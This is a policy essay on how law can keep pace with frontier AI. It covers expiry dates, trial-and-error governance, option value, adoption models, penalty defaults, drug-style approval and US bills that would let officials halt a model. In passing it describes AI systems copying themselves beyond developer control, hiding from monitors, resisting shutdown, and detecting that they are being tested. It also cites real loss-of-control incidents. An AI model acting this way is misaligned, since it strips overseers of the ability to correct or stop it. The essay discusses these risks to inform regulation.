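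Expiry dates make legislators return to a law. The federal override of state AI laws in the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would last three years, long enough for ten doublings, or about thousandfold growth, at the rate METR currently measures. An expiry date does not guarantee that legislators will learn anything. Congress put time limits on some of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, then renewed them several times with few changes. It made major revisions in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden's disclosures gave it new information, and in 2020 it let three of the powers lapse because it could not agree on terms. If a safety requirement expired during a similar deadlock, nothing would replace it. Legislators can reduce this danger by keeping the old requirement in force until they adopt a new one.

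Officials could use AI to speed up their own work. Models can already sort incident reports, compare hundreds of pages of safety frameworks and draft replies to public comments. But most of the delay may come from consultation periods, negotiations and votes. If these take up eight months of a 12-month process, and AI cuts the other four months to one, the process would still take nine months. Growth during the lag would fall from 10 times to about 5.7 times. METR's finding about evaluation design suggests that people should still decide what to measure. An agency that used a developer's model to review that developer would also need a way to check the model's answers.

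The other way to reduce the ratio L/d is to increase *d*. Doubling the time that capabilities take to double has the same effect as halving the review lag, so over a 12-month lag, capabilities would grow 3.2 times instead of 10. Altman and Brockman's proposed limits and California's recommended cap on recursive self-improvement could both have this effect, and Lost Coast Outpost reports that the state senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development. Slower development would give the rest of the cycle more time, including peer review and the study of near misses. But a government would have to get such a law through the same slow process, and developers outside its jurisdiction might continue at full speed. Slower development would also delay the benefits of better models.

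### Whether law should chase technology at all

Some lawyers think rules shouldn't try to keep pace with technology at all. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996), the American judge Frank Easterbrook argued that lawmakers who understood little about the internet should improve general laws on property and contract instead of writing special ones for it. The equivalent for AI would be a duty of reasonable care that applies to any model, however capable, without a compute threshold.

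Frequent revision has drawbacks too. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that a legal system can fail by changing its rules so often that people cannot plan around them. Large AI companies can afford lawyers to follow each change, while small ones may struggle. Reopening a law also gives its opponents another chance to weaken it, as some critics believe happened with the digital omnibus.

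Lawmakers who wait for better evidence before writing special rules face the evidence dilemma again, because serious harm may come first. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, see SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. But they expect California's early choices in implementing the law to shape how the state manages risk for years, so even a law designed for learning may be hard to change.

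General duties still leave someone to decide what reasonable care means for a developer testing a model that can break into other companies' computers. Courts usually decide such questions after someone has suffered harm, and a lawsuit can take years, so their review lag may be longer than a legislature's. Officials can issue provisional guidance sooner. A legislature could therefore write a lasting duty to prevent severe harm into a statute, along with duties to test models and report incidents, and let officials revise the technical details. Fuller's objection would then apply mainly to those details, and companies could rely on the statutory duties when they plan.

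## When a trial could cause harm that cannot be undone

Even if officials could change a rule overnight, they could not reverse some of the harm that led them to change it. Experimentalist governance treats errors as a source of knowledge, which assumes that people can recover from them. That assumption would be in doubt even if AI capabilities grew slowly.

### Four conditions for learning from error

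People can learn by trial if their errors meet four conditions:

1. **Someone notices the error.** A mistake that nobody detects teaches nothing and continues.
2. **The harm is bounded.** It must stay small enough for people to survive it and try something else.
3. **People can correct it.** They can stop the activity and repair most of the damage, or compensate those it hurt.
4. **The error is informative about the next case.** The next trial must resemble the last one closely enough for the lesson to apply.

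Critics argue that some errors with frontier AI would not meet at least one of these conditions, and that governments therefore cannot rely on trials to control them. The argument also depends on the premise that people can learn about these errors only by making them, which is often false. Aircraft engineers, for example, learn how much load a wing can bear by bending it in a hangar until it breaks.

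A biased hiring tool meets the conditions fairly well. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a US government claim that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One rejected applicant had resubmitted the same application with a later date of birth and was offered an interview. The claim covered about 200 applicants to one company, which agreed to pay them and invite them to reapply if it resumed hiring. Other employers could check their own software by changing the date of birth on an application.

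The conditions would hold less well if thousands of employers bought the same biased tool, because a person rejected by all of them might lose years of income. Rejected applicants also rarely see how the software treated others. Regulators can make such bias easier to find. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) notes in its comments to the White House that New York City requires bias audits of hiring tools and California requires employers to keep the relevant data for four years.

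Mistakes are harder to correct once a model's weights are published. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. About a week later someone posted them publicly, and Meta had no way to retrieve the copies. Misuse is also harder to notice, because the developer has no record of what people do with a model on their own computers. But the harm is limited by what the model can do. LLaMA is now far behind the frontier, so the permanent copies matter little. They would matter much more if the model could guide someone through making a pathogen. A developer can learn a good deal about a model's abilities before publishing its weights.

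Loss of control over an AI system ranges from minor to permanent. The incidents of 2026 met the conditions, though sometimes poorly. People noticed some of them months late, but they could still stop the models and tighten the test environments. A more capable model might copy itself to computers outside its developer's control, hide from its monitors and resist shutdown. Such a loss of control would fail the first three conditions at once, because people would need the control they had lost to correct it. If they never regained it, the fourth condition would not matter. Nobody knows how likely this is, but the objection holds as long as the probability is too large to ignore.

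### Wildavsky's defence of trial and error

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that taking risks makes life safer. He accepted that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm in advance, but thought it usually did better by learning to recover from errors.

*Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short 1990) describes two strategies that Wildavsky compared. Under anticipation, which he called "trial without error", a central authority slows down trials to prevent errors. Under resilience, many people try things quickly and correct what goes wrong. Wildavsky thought anticipation was self-defeating, because the same thing often brings both danger and safety. A new drug may poison some patients and save many more, and a regulator who looks only for harm will count the poisonings but not the deaths the drug would have prevented. He wanted officials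 to judge a technology by its net benefit.

Wildavsky wrote that people must "sample the unknown in small doses" so that they can still cope with surprises. He also proposed a "rule of sacrifice", by which a system stays stable because its parts take risks and sometimes fail. If one restaurant goes bankrupt after trying a new menu, other restaurants learn from its failure and the town still has places to eat. But as Short points out, this works only if one part can fail without bringing down the others, and the harm from a serious error at one frontier developer might spread beyond that company.

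Wildavsky would choose anticipation when people can predict what will happen and know what to do about it. Otherwise he prefers resilience, because officials are likely to guard against the wrong danger at great expense. Frontier AI calls for resilience by that test, since experts disagree about both the dangers and the remedies.

*The Prophylactic Presidency*, an earlier essay (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978), offers a different test. It says that if the slightest error could spread through a system and cause catastrophe, people would need to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover". The two tests conflict when people understand a danger poorly and could not recover from it. The second test is the better guide then, because ignorance makes anticipation less accurate but does not make recovery possible. Officials who follow it will, however, forbid some things that would have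 been safe.

Wildavsky took the long decline in death rates as evidence that new technologies bring more safety than danger. Short replies that governments contributed to the decline by monitoring public health, which was a form of anticipation. Short also thinks Wildavsky paid too little attention to fairness, because the people harmed by an error are often not those who chose to run the trial.

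### The value of keeping options open

Environmental economists have studied a similar choice since the 1970s. A government that floods a valley for a dam cannot get the valley back, but one that leaves it alone can still build the dam later. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that this difference strengthens the case for waiting. The economist Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year.

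Suppose a dam would be worth 100. The intact valley will turn out to be worth either 40 or 140, with equal probability, so its expected value is 90. A government that compared only expected values would build now and expect to gain 10.

Suppose the government could instead learn the valley's true value by waiting a year, at a cost of 5. If the valley proved to be worth 40, the government would build the dam and gain 60. If it proved to be worth 140, the government would leave the valley alone and gain nothing. The expected gain from waiting is therefore (60 + 0) / 2 − 5, or 25. Waiting without learning anything would yield only 10 − 5, or 5. Economists call the difference of 20 quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

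The argument holds even for a government that isn't timid, like the one in this example, which treats a gain of 10 and a loss of 10 as equally important. But it requires that information about the valley's value arrive whether or not anyone builds. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) calls this "independent learning". If the government could discover the valley's value only by flooding it, it would lose 5 by waiting and learn nothing.

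### When a trial pays

The same reasoning applies to a trial of an AI system. Suppose the system yields a benefit B in each period of use. With probability q it is harmful, in which case the trial causes harm H before people stop it. For simplicity, suppose also that people receive B during the trial whether or not the system is harmful, and that they value future benefits as highly as present ones.

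If waiting for one period would reveal the same facts, the only advantage of an immediate trial is one extra period of benefit. The trial then pays only if

B > qH

When q = 0.1, the expected harm is 0.1H, so the trial is worth running if H is less than 10B. It is worth running if H is 5B, because the expected harm is 0.5B, but not if H is 1000B, because the expected harm is then 100B, a hundred times the benefit of going first.

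Now suppose that only the trial can reveal the facts, and that ten more periods of use will follow if the system proves safe. The alternative is never to use it. The trial pays if

B + (1 − q) × 10B > qH

With q = 0.1, the left side is 10B, so the trial is worth running if H is less than 100B. The need to learn by doing raises the acceptable harm tenfold, but a harm of 1000B is still far above that limit.

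If q were one in 100,000, even a trial that risked a harm of 1000B would pass easily. Under uncertainty, however, nobody can put a figure on q, and nobody has a reliable estimate of H for a permanent loss of control. The example therefore shows which facts matter, but it cannot be used to decide whether to run a particular trial.

Running many trials at once, as when many countries test their own rules, raises the total risk. Experimentalists like parallel trials because they provide more results to compare. If each of fifty independent trials has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. Keeping the total at 1% would require limiting each trial's risk to about 0.02%. The benefits do not grow at the same rate as the risk, because people usually learn less from the fiftieth trial than from the second.

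If trials share a hidden flaw, the chance that any of them goes wrong is smaller than if each had its own, but the chance that they all go wrong together is larger. In March 2006, researchers at a London hospital gave an experimental antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy volunteers, about ten minutes apart. The dose was about 500 times smaller than one that had not harmed monkeys. All six men suffered multiple organ failure but survived. An expert group later recommended leaving enough time between the first volunteers for any reaction to appear. With that gap, one man would still have fallen ill, but the researchers could have spared the other five.

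Spacing out trials helps when the harm from the first failure is limited. When a single failure would be a catastrophe for everyone, people have to make each trial less risky or run fewer trials.

### Why economists disagree about delaying AI

Economists who have modelled AI adoption reach different conclusions partly because they disagree about whether waiting reveals harm. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy that can switch to a new technology one sector at a time. The new technology improves faster than the old one but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster happens, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and the more capable the technology has become, the greater the damage.

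Society starts with an estimate μ of the probability that a disaster will ever happen, and lowers it as time passes without one. If disasters arrive at an average rate of λ per year when the technology is dangerous, the estimate changes at the rate

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

In the paper's numerical example, μ, the estimated probability that a disaster is coming, starts at 20%. Any disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to adopt slowly at first and faster later, reaching full adoption after about 40 years.

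If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years, even though a better technology brings larger benefits. Its potential damage also grows faster, and when benefits will keep growing for a long time, a short delay gives up only a small part of the total. This holds when the damage is large, but in sectors where it would be smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

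Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt the technology too early when they bear only part of the damage. They show that a government can improve on this by letting the less dangerous sectors choose freely when to adopt and making the others wait. They advise caution in interpreting their conclusions, and the specific dates depend on figures that nobody knows well.

Their most important assumption is that society learns at the same speed regardless of how many sectors use the technology. They defend it by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, and they leave the study of experimentation through early adoption to future work.

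The economist Joshua Gans (2024) makes the opposite assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. In his two-period model, harm shows up only through real use, and wider use is more likely to reveal it. He compares this with Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption, which he calls "lab learning". The table gives his results for how the chance to learn changes first-period adoption. An optimist is someone who would adopt the technology even with no chance to learn more, and a pessimist would not.

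| | People can reverse adoption | People cannot reverse adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Learning through use | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, and pessimists may adopt faster |
| Learning in the laboratory | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, and pessimists do not change |

Suppose full use of a technology yields a benefit of 1 in each period. The technology has a 20% chance of being harmful, in which case full use does damage of 5. The expected damage is 1, so adoption gains nothing on average unless people learn whether the technology is harmful. In Gans's model, if people can reverse adoption, they do best to adopt fully at once and stop if harm appears. If they can't, they do best to adopt halfway. Then, if the technology is harmful, they have a 50% chance of finding out in the first period and are committed to only half of the damage in the second.

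Gans writes mainly about harms with precedents, such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. Many of these depend on how people respond to AI, which is hard to reproduce in a laboratory. A school, for example, may not discover whether students learn less with a chatbot until they have used one for a year. His assumption fits such harms better than Acemoglu and Lensman's does. It fits loss of control badly, because people might not learn that they cannot control an AI until it has already caused a disaster.

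In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a company that learns both by expanding a technology and by waiting, and that can't undo an expansion. Some side effects may appear only when enough people have used the technology for enough time, so expanding faster does not always reveal them sooner. They recommend a speed limit that caps how far the technology may expand in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives.

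The regulator often knows less than the company and cannot be sure how much the company cares about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that even then, an adjustable cap gives the best guarantee against the worst case. The cap stops a company from expanding too fast. A company that expands more slowly than the cap allows probably knows something the regulator does not, so its caution also benefits society. If the cap is suitably designed, the regulator has no reason to abandon it later.

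The cap resembles the experimentalist cycle because it is provisional and changes with the results. But harm in the model rises smoothly with the scale of the technology, so a small expansion can do only a little damage. That assumption is reasonable for a hiring tool that spreads from ten employers to a hundred. It may be wrong for a frontier AI system that runs only inside its developer's offices, where one copy might cause a serious loss of control.

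### How experimentalists can reply

Experimentalists can point out that their theory draws on nuclear power and aviation, which Sabel and Simon describe as fields "where breakdown threatens catastrophe". Both industries learn without waiting for a disaster.

Experimentalism need not mean trying things to see what happens, since nuclear operators learn within limits that engineers and regulators have set beforehand. At Three Mile Island, the containment building kept most of the radioactive material inside, and the industry survived and reformed itself. The Soviet reactor at Chernobyl exploded in 1986 during a safety test, after its operators had disabled several protective systems. It had no comparable containment building, and people still cannot live in much of the surrounding area.

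Chernobyl also partly supports the experimentalists' case. Tests at Soviet reactors in 1983 had shown that inserting the control rods, which should reduce a reactor's power, could briefly increase it. The designers had not fixed the flaw, and the operators did not understand the danger. Better sharing of test results might have prevented the explosion. However, frontier AI developers have no proven equivalent of a containment building, and they lack the decades of physics that engineers can use to calculate what such a building must withstand.

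Another reply is that people can run trials in stages. Sabel and Simon describe contracts between two companies that want to develop something neither can specify in advance. The companies meet regularly to review progress, and either can leave at several points. A developer could likewise give a new model to a few testers, then to selected customers, and then to the public, stopping if a problem appeared.

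OpenAI released the weights of its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019. It published the smallest version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full version in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Each release was irreversible, but people could study the smaller models before OpenAI published the next one. This shows that staged publication is possible, but it is a weak test of whether staging prevents disasters, because GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless.

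A staged trial works if the harm at each stage is limited and the results predict what will happen at the next stage. Gradually adding ordinary users reveals little about malicious users or about a danger that begins during training, a limitation that regulatory sandboxes share. For loss of control, the stages would have to be levels of capability, and a developer would have to show that it could contain its current model before making a stronger one.

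Experimentalists can also reply that a fixed rule can itself do irreversible harm. If a rule delays a treatment that would have saved some patients, lifting the rule later does not bring them back. Rules can also be hard to remove, because companies spend money complying with them and some come to depend on them. Robert Pindyck's *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (2001) therefore treats the timing of a policy as a problem in which acting and waiting both have irreversible costs. The economist Charles Sims notes that irreversible damage favours stricter environmental policy, while sunk costs and political inflexibility favour looser policy, and that the second effect is often larger.

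ICLE makes this case for AI. It recommends "strategic forbearance", in which governments apply existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety while they gather evidence, which keeps open the option of writing better rules later. It cites the policy analyst Adam Thierer's account of how detailed telecommunications rules in the 1980s and 1990s delayed digital networks and mobile phones. It also describes how General Motors asked in 2018 for permission to test a self-driving car that did not fit rules written for human drivers. The regulator took 15 months to invite public comments, and the company withdrew its request in 2020 without having received an answer.

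Some of ICLE's evidence is about inconsistent laws rather than acting too early. It cites an estimate that differing state privacy laws could cost companies more than $1 trillion over ten years. Most of that would come from the differences between the laws, and the future costs would stop if Congress replaced the state laws with one national law.

ICLE's main precedent is a 2004 law on commercial spaceflight. It barred the Federal Aviation Administration from regulating passenger safety until the industry had more experience, unless a serious incident occurred. Congress has extended the ban several times, most recently to 2028. Companies must tell passengers about the risks in writing and get their consent, and the agency still licenses launches to protect everyone else. ICLE credits the law with helping build a thriving industry, though satellite launches and NASA contracts probably mattered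 more.

Passenger spaceflight meets all four conditions for learning by trial. In 2014 the SpaceShipTwo rocket plane broke apart during a test flight, killing one of its two pilots. Investigators found that he had unlocked part of the tail too early and that the design did not protect against this mistake. The company added a device to prevent it. The victim was a professional test pilot, and nobody on the ground was hurt. The law let companies experiment on people who had accepted the danger but kept advance controls to protect everyone else. For frontier AI, the same division would support considerable freedom for a hiring tool and much less for a model that could start an epidemic.

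The earlier calculation can include the benefits lost when a rule lasts too long. Suppose that waiting one period would reveal whether a system is safe, but that officials would then take ten more periods to lift the ban on a safe one. An immediate trial would avoid that delay. With q = 0.1, the trial would be worthwhile if H were under 100B, compared with 10B if officials lifted the ban as soon as they knew the system was safe. Slow officials therefore strengthen the case for moderately risky trials. But a trial with a potential harm of 1000B would be worthwhile only if the unnecessary ban would otherwise last at least about 110 periods.

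### Disasters without warning

If a disaster gives no warning, comparing developers' results can make matters worse. Suppose one developer spends heavily on containing its models, while another saves the money and runs a 1% annual risk of catastrophe. The careless developer has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90). Until one happens, it will seem as safe as its rival and will probably release better products sooner. Peers who judged by results would advise the careful developer to copy it.

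Reviewers can avoid this mistake by examining each developer's reasons as well as its record, as Sabel and Simon would want. They could ask what would stop the model if its monitoring failed, and how the developer knows. Peer review of this kind can work without a warning, but only if reviewers understand the danger before they have seen it.

The reply about nuclear and aviation practice therefore holds only for learning within limits that someone has set and tested in advance. Likewise, staging works only if each stage is made safe by a barrier that would hold even if the model were dangerous, such as running it on a computer with no network connection. If the only evidence that a stage is safe is that the previous one went well, staging will not prevent a disaster that comes without warning.

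The argument about irreversible rules is still useful as advice on how to write a limit. Officials can keep the limit narrow, state what evidence would justify lifting it and set a date for that decision, so that a mistaken limit does less harm. The argument does not justify a trial that could end in catastrophe, unless the probability of catastrophe is very small.

Tests before a trial can lower that probability. In the earlier example of a system that only real use can fully assess, q = 0.1 and H = 1000B. If a laboratory test caught half of all harmful systems and never rejected a safe one, a system that passed would still have a 5.3% chance of being harmful, and the trial would be worth running only if H were under about 200B. To justify the trial at H = 1000B, the test would have to catch just over 90% of harmful systems. Nobody knows what share of dangerous frontier models today's tests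 would catch, especially when models can recognise a test.

A developer that benefits from a release has a reason to overestimate that share. So when a trial's worst outcome is irreversible and would fall mostly on outsiders, there is a good case for having someone else judge the evidence first, which is the purpose of advance approval.

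## Penalties, advance approval and the power to stop a release

Whoever judges the evidence for a dangerous trial needs the power to refuse permission for the trial. Democratic experimentalism leaves much to discretion and discussion, but its defenders want both backed by some compulsion. Reviewers ask developers to describe their mistakes to people who may use that information against them, and a developer that loses nothing by withholding it can attend every meeting while disclosing very little.

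### Penalty defaults

The term "penalty default" comes from contract law. When a contract leaves a point open, a court fills the gap with a default rule, and lawyers had usually assumed that the best rule was the one most parties would have chosen. In 1989 Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that courts should sometimes choose a rule one party dislikes, so that this party reveals information it would otherwise withhold. In the English case *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854), a carrier was late in delivering a mill's broken crankshaft to the engineers who were to replace it, and the mill stood idle. The court held that the carrier did not owe the lost profits because it could not have foreseen them. A mill owner who wants to recover such losses therefore has to tell the carrier about them in advance.

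Sabel and Zeitlin extend the idea to regulation, where even the best-informed party's knowledge soon goes out of date. One of their examples is the Florence Electricity Forum, in which officials and electricity companies began meeting in 1998 to work out rules for a European market. Charges for sending power across borders were especially contentious. A trader moving electricity from France to the Netherlands through Belgium might have to pay each network on the way. When talks stalled, the European Commission threatened to use its powers over competition, mergers and state subsidies. Those powers work case by case and after the event, so the Commission could have challenged one operator's charges but could not have designed a system for the continent. The companies preferred to keep negotiating because they could not predict where a series of legal cases would leave them.

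A penalty default is a rule that takes effect when the parties fail to produce one themselves or to share what they know, whereas an ordinary fine punishes a company for breaking an existing rule. The default need not be a good rule, because its purpose is to make the parties find a better one.

A penalty default also differs from ordinary bargaining under threat, which scholars call bargaining in the "shadow of hierarchy". Sabel and Zeitlin find such bargaining in the EU's Social Dialogue, in which employers and unions negotiate agreements that can become EU law. The two sides reach an agreement only when EU institutions are ready to legislate and both sides expect to do better by negotiating. By 2007 that had happened six times. The official alternative in such cases is tolerable, but they argue that in Florence it was plainly unworkable.

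The distinction is less sharp than they suggest. The EU legislated on cross-border electricity charges in 2003, so its officials had some power to act. But the legislation built on arrangements that the forum had already worked out, and it left many details to later negotiation.

### Whether developers would reveal their failures

Experimentalist governance is supposed to arise when no single actor can impose its own solution. Frontier AI only partly meets this condition. Officials cannot write a good safety plan for a model they do not understand, but a developer can adopt its own plan and release the model if nobody has the power to stop it, which is roughly the position in the United States. A power to block releases would bring the parties closer to the balance the theory requires, because officials could stop a developer from imposing a bad plan even though they still could not write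 a good one themselves.

A few companies also hold most of the knowledge about how frontier models fail. They run the training, keep the logs and decide what outside evaluators see. Each has some reason to be open, since customers and officials may punish a cover-up more than a mistake. But admitting a failure can delay a release, lead to a lawsuit and give rivals an advantage. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders that AI companies had "not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models". The RubyGems case partly supports their claim, though OpenAI may not have known what its agents had done.

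A large fine may not outweigh these incentives. Suppose a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion discovers a serious flaw just before a release. Reporting it would delay the release by two months and cost €100 million. The largest fine under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models would be 3% of turnover, or €600 million. If the developer puts its chance of being caught at 10%, the expected fine is at most €60 million, so concealing the flaw is cheaper than reporting it. The chance would have to exceed one in six for the maximum fine to make reporting cheaper.

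A penalty default could make it expensive for a developer to withhold information about a model. The law might treat any frontier model as dangerous, and keep it off the market, until independent evaluators had tested it. The developer would then lose €50 million for every month it withheld the model from them, whatever its chance of being caught. A company with a safe model would want the tests at once, and a rival that refused them would look as if it had something to hide. Regulators would still need fines to deter companies from giving evaluators false or selective evidence. The default would also achieve much less if a model behaved well only because it detected that it was being tested.

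Governments could also set a default for developers as a group. If the developers had not built a working system for sharing near misses by a certain date, each would need official approval for every release. This would create by law something like the sense of shared fate that nuclear utilities had after Three Mile Island. But the company with the best model on sale might welcome a freeze that stopped its rivals from catching up. A government that relies on these models, or fears falling behind another country, might also never carry out the threat, and developers who expected it to back down would have little reason to disclose anything.

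### Sanctions in the EU and California

The EU has the stronger powers. The Commission can now demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so, and fine a developer that refuses access or gives incomplete or misleading answers. The power to fine incomplete answers is useful even when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous, because the Commission can use it without showing that the model has caused harm.

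The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. To demand measures against a systemic risk, it needs a "serious and substantiated concern" from its own evaluation. It can first open talks with the developer and make the resulting commitments binding. By October, its only known use of the new powers was to send formal requests for information. These powers also depend mainly on the EU market, so recalling a model from sale does not stop its developer from running it internally in California.

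Under SB 53, a large developer faces a civil penalty if it fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report a critical safety incident or breaks its own safety framework. The penalty rises with the severity of the violation, up to $1 million. For a developer just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue. SB 53 gives no official the power to take a model off the market, so a developer that has published no framework can keep selling while the attorney general sues.

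### Approving models like medicines

Under advance approval, a developer may not proceed until an authority accepts its evidence. The usual model is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines how well this system would suit frontier AI. It defines approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a regulator's power to veto based on the test results.

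Each part of the combination strengthens the other. Companies test more because the regulator normally demands more evidence than they would gather on their own. They also have reason to behave well over many years. A drug company earns most from its newest products, so even a very profitable one will soon need the regulator's approval again. The same should be true of AI developers, which replace their models several times a year.

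Frontier AI fits the drug model in other ways. Few companies can afford to train the largest models, and training them requires data centres that officials or computing suppliers can detect. Carpenter and Ezell think approval may work best in an industry with a few large firms, which a regulator can get to know. But they warn that cheaper training could let many smaller organisations enter the industry.

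Carpenter and Ezell find that drug approval is a poorer fit for AI when it comes to what the regulator would have to approve. A drug is a particular molecule that stays the same in every patient. Anyone with a model's weights can modify them, and a customer can make an unchanged model more dangerous by giving it new tools, so the regulator would have to decide which changes create a new product. A failed drug can also sit on a shelf without hurting anyone, whereas an unreleased model might be stolen or escape during a test. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether approval should come before a large training run. Requiring approval only before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the model mainly responsible was still being tested.

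Measurement is a greater problem. Drug regulators know that many medicines damage the liver, and they can count the cases among thousands of patients. Nobody has a comparable sample of AI catastrophes. Evaluators can attack a model in the ways they think an enemy would, but they may miss threats they have not imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the financial stress tests before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

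Staffing and follow-up are also difficult. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, while the AI Office's safety unit had just over 40 people in 2026. A veto loses much of its force once the regulator has approved a product, and even the FDA struggles with follow-up after a drug is on sale. Companies whose drugs it approved in 2008 had promised 85 further studies, and five years later they had completed 26.

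Drug approval depends on staged experiments. A company normally tests a drug on animals, then on a few healthy volunteers, and then on larger groups of patients, and the regulator can stop the process along the way. The rules also developed through trial and error. A 1906 law let federal officials act only against medicines already on sale. In 1938, after a toxic medicine killed more than 100 people, Congress required evidence of safety before sale. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, it added a requirement for evidence of effectiveness. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that registration, reporting and early testing could similarly teach officials how to run an approval system for AI.

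They recognise the danger in this route. The drug laws improved after disasters from which society could recover, but the most severe AI risks might leave conditions "from which it is hard to escape". Their analysis gives good reason to doubt that a regulator could certify a frontier model as safe. It is a weaker objection to a narrower power to refuse permission when a developer cannot show, for instance, that its test environment is isolated from the internet, because an engineer can check that without knowing everything the model might do.

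Approval also takes time. The FDA aims to decide on an ordinary new drug within ten months of accepting the application. At the latest growth rate METR reports, AI models' time horizons would grow about sevenfold in that period. While the public waited for a model, its developer would be working internally with much more capable ones, so a slow approval process would shift more of the danger inside the laboratory.

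### Who could stop a model in the United States

Federal officials currently rely on cooperation. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 set up what Mondaq (2026) describes as a voluntary framework for government access to certain advanced models before release. Several proposals would add a power to stop a release, but they differ over who could use it and what they would have to show.

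| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Evidence required | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk, or a preliminary determination for the first 45 days | Introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 |
| House "kill switch" bill | The Department of Homeland Security | Certain emergency situations | Announced in July 2026 |
| Senate draft | The federal government | A judgement that the model is unsafe, with the details still under negotiation | No text published by mid-September 2026 |
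| Anthropic's draft | A court, at the government's request | Proof of imminent catastrophic risk | Leaked in October 2026, with some wording due for revision |
| SAFE AI Act | The federal government | A "serious and immediate danger" | Outline released on 19 November 2026, with the bill still to come |

The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the draft Great American AI Act. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. That order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding of fact and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a fresh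 finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order, and then go to court. Disobeying an order could bring a penalty of $10 million a day.

Under the full text, published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan as *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, which closes an obvious loophole. The rule on technical evidence is weaker, because the Secretary would have to prepare a technical assessment before making a finding only if the department had already published relevant methods. A department that had published none could skip the assessment, so it would have little reason to develop them.

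Much would depend on how a court interpreted "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a present or impending one, and a catastrophic risk is itself only a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. A court might therefore accept an order against a model that could help a terrorist next year, or require a danger expected within days. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* objects that the government could see a lot but act only on large events. Three of the bill's four categories of reportable incident require no harm, but an incident in one of those three would not by itself justify an order.

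To supply the evidence, the bill would require the largest developers to hire licensed independent verification organisations with broad access to the developers' records, staff and systems. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have up to a year after the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. Even if the department issued that licence the day it finished the rules, developers could go 18 months without a verifier. At the current rate, time horizons would grow 32-fold in that time.

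Verifiers would also need reliable tests. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that the evaluations and audits in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework rely on methods that do not yet exist. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that this gap is a reason to license verifiers, because steady demand would attract money and talent to the science of measurement. That is plausible in the long run, but in the meantime a verifier's approval would be weak evidence of safety, although a verifier could still find serious faults.

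The Senate draft might set a lower bar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises a Reuters report that negotiators wanted to let the government block the release of certain models judged unsafe, and to require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. A company could challenge the decision to block a model in federal court. As reported, the power applied to release, so it might not cover a model that a company used only internally. The senators had not settled how much power the government would hold, and they disagreed about who should run the tests.

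Anthropic's draft would let officials block a model only if they showed a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence, The Next Web reported in October 2026. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model could be stopped before the case against it was argued. Requiring a judge's agreement in advance protects a company from a mistaken or vindictive official, but it also leaves the model running while the government gathers evidence, most of which the company holds. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws.

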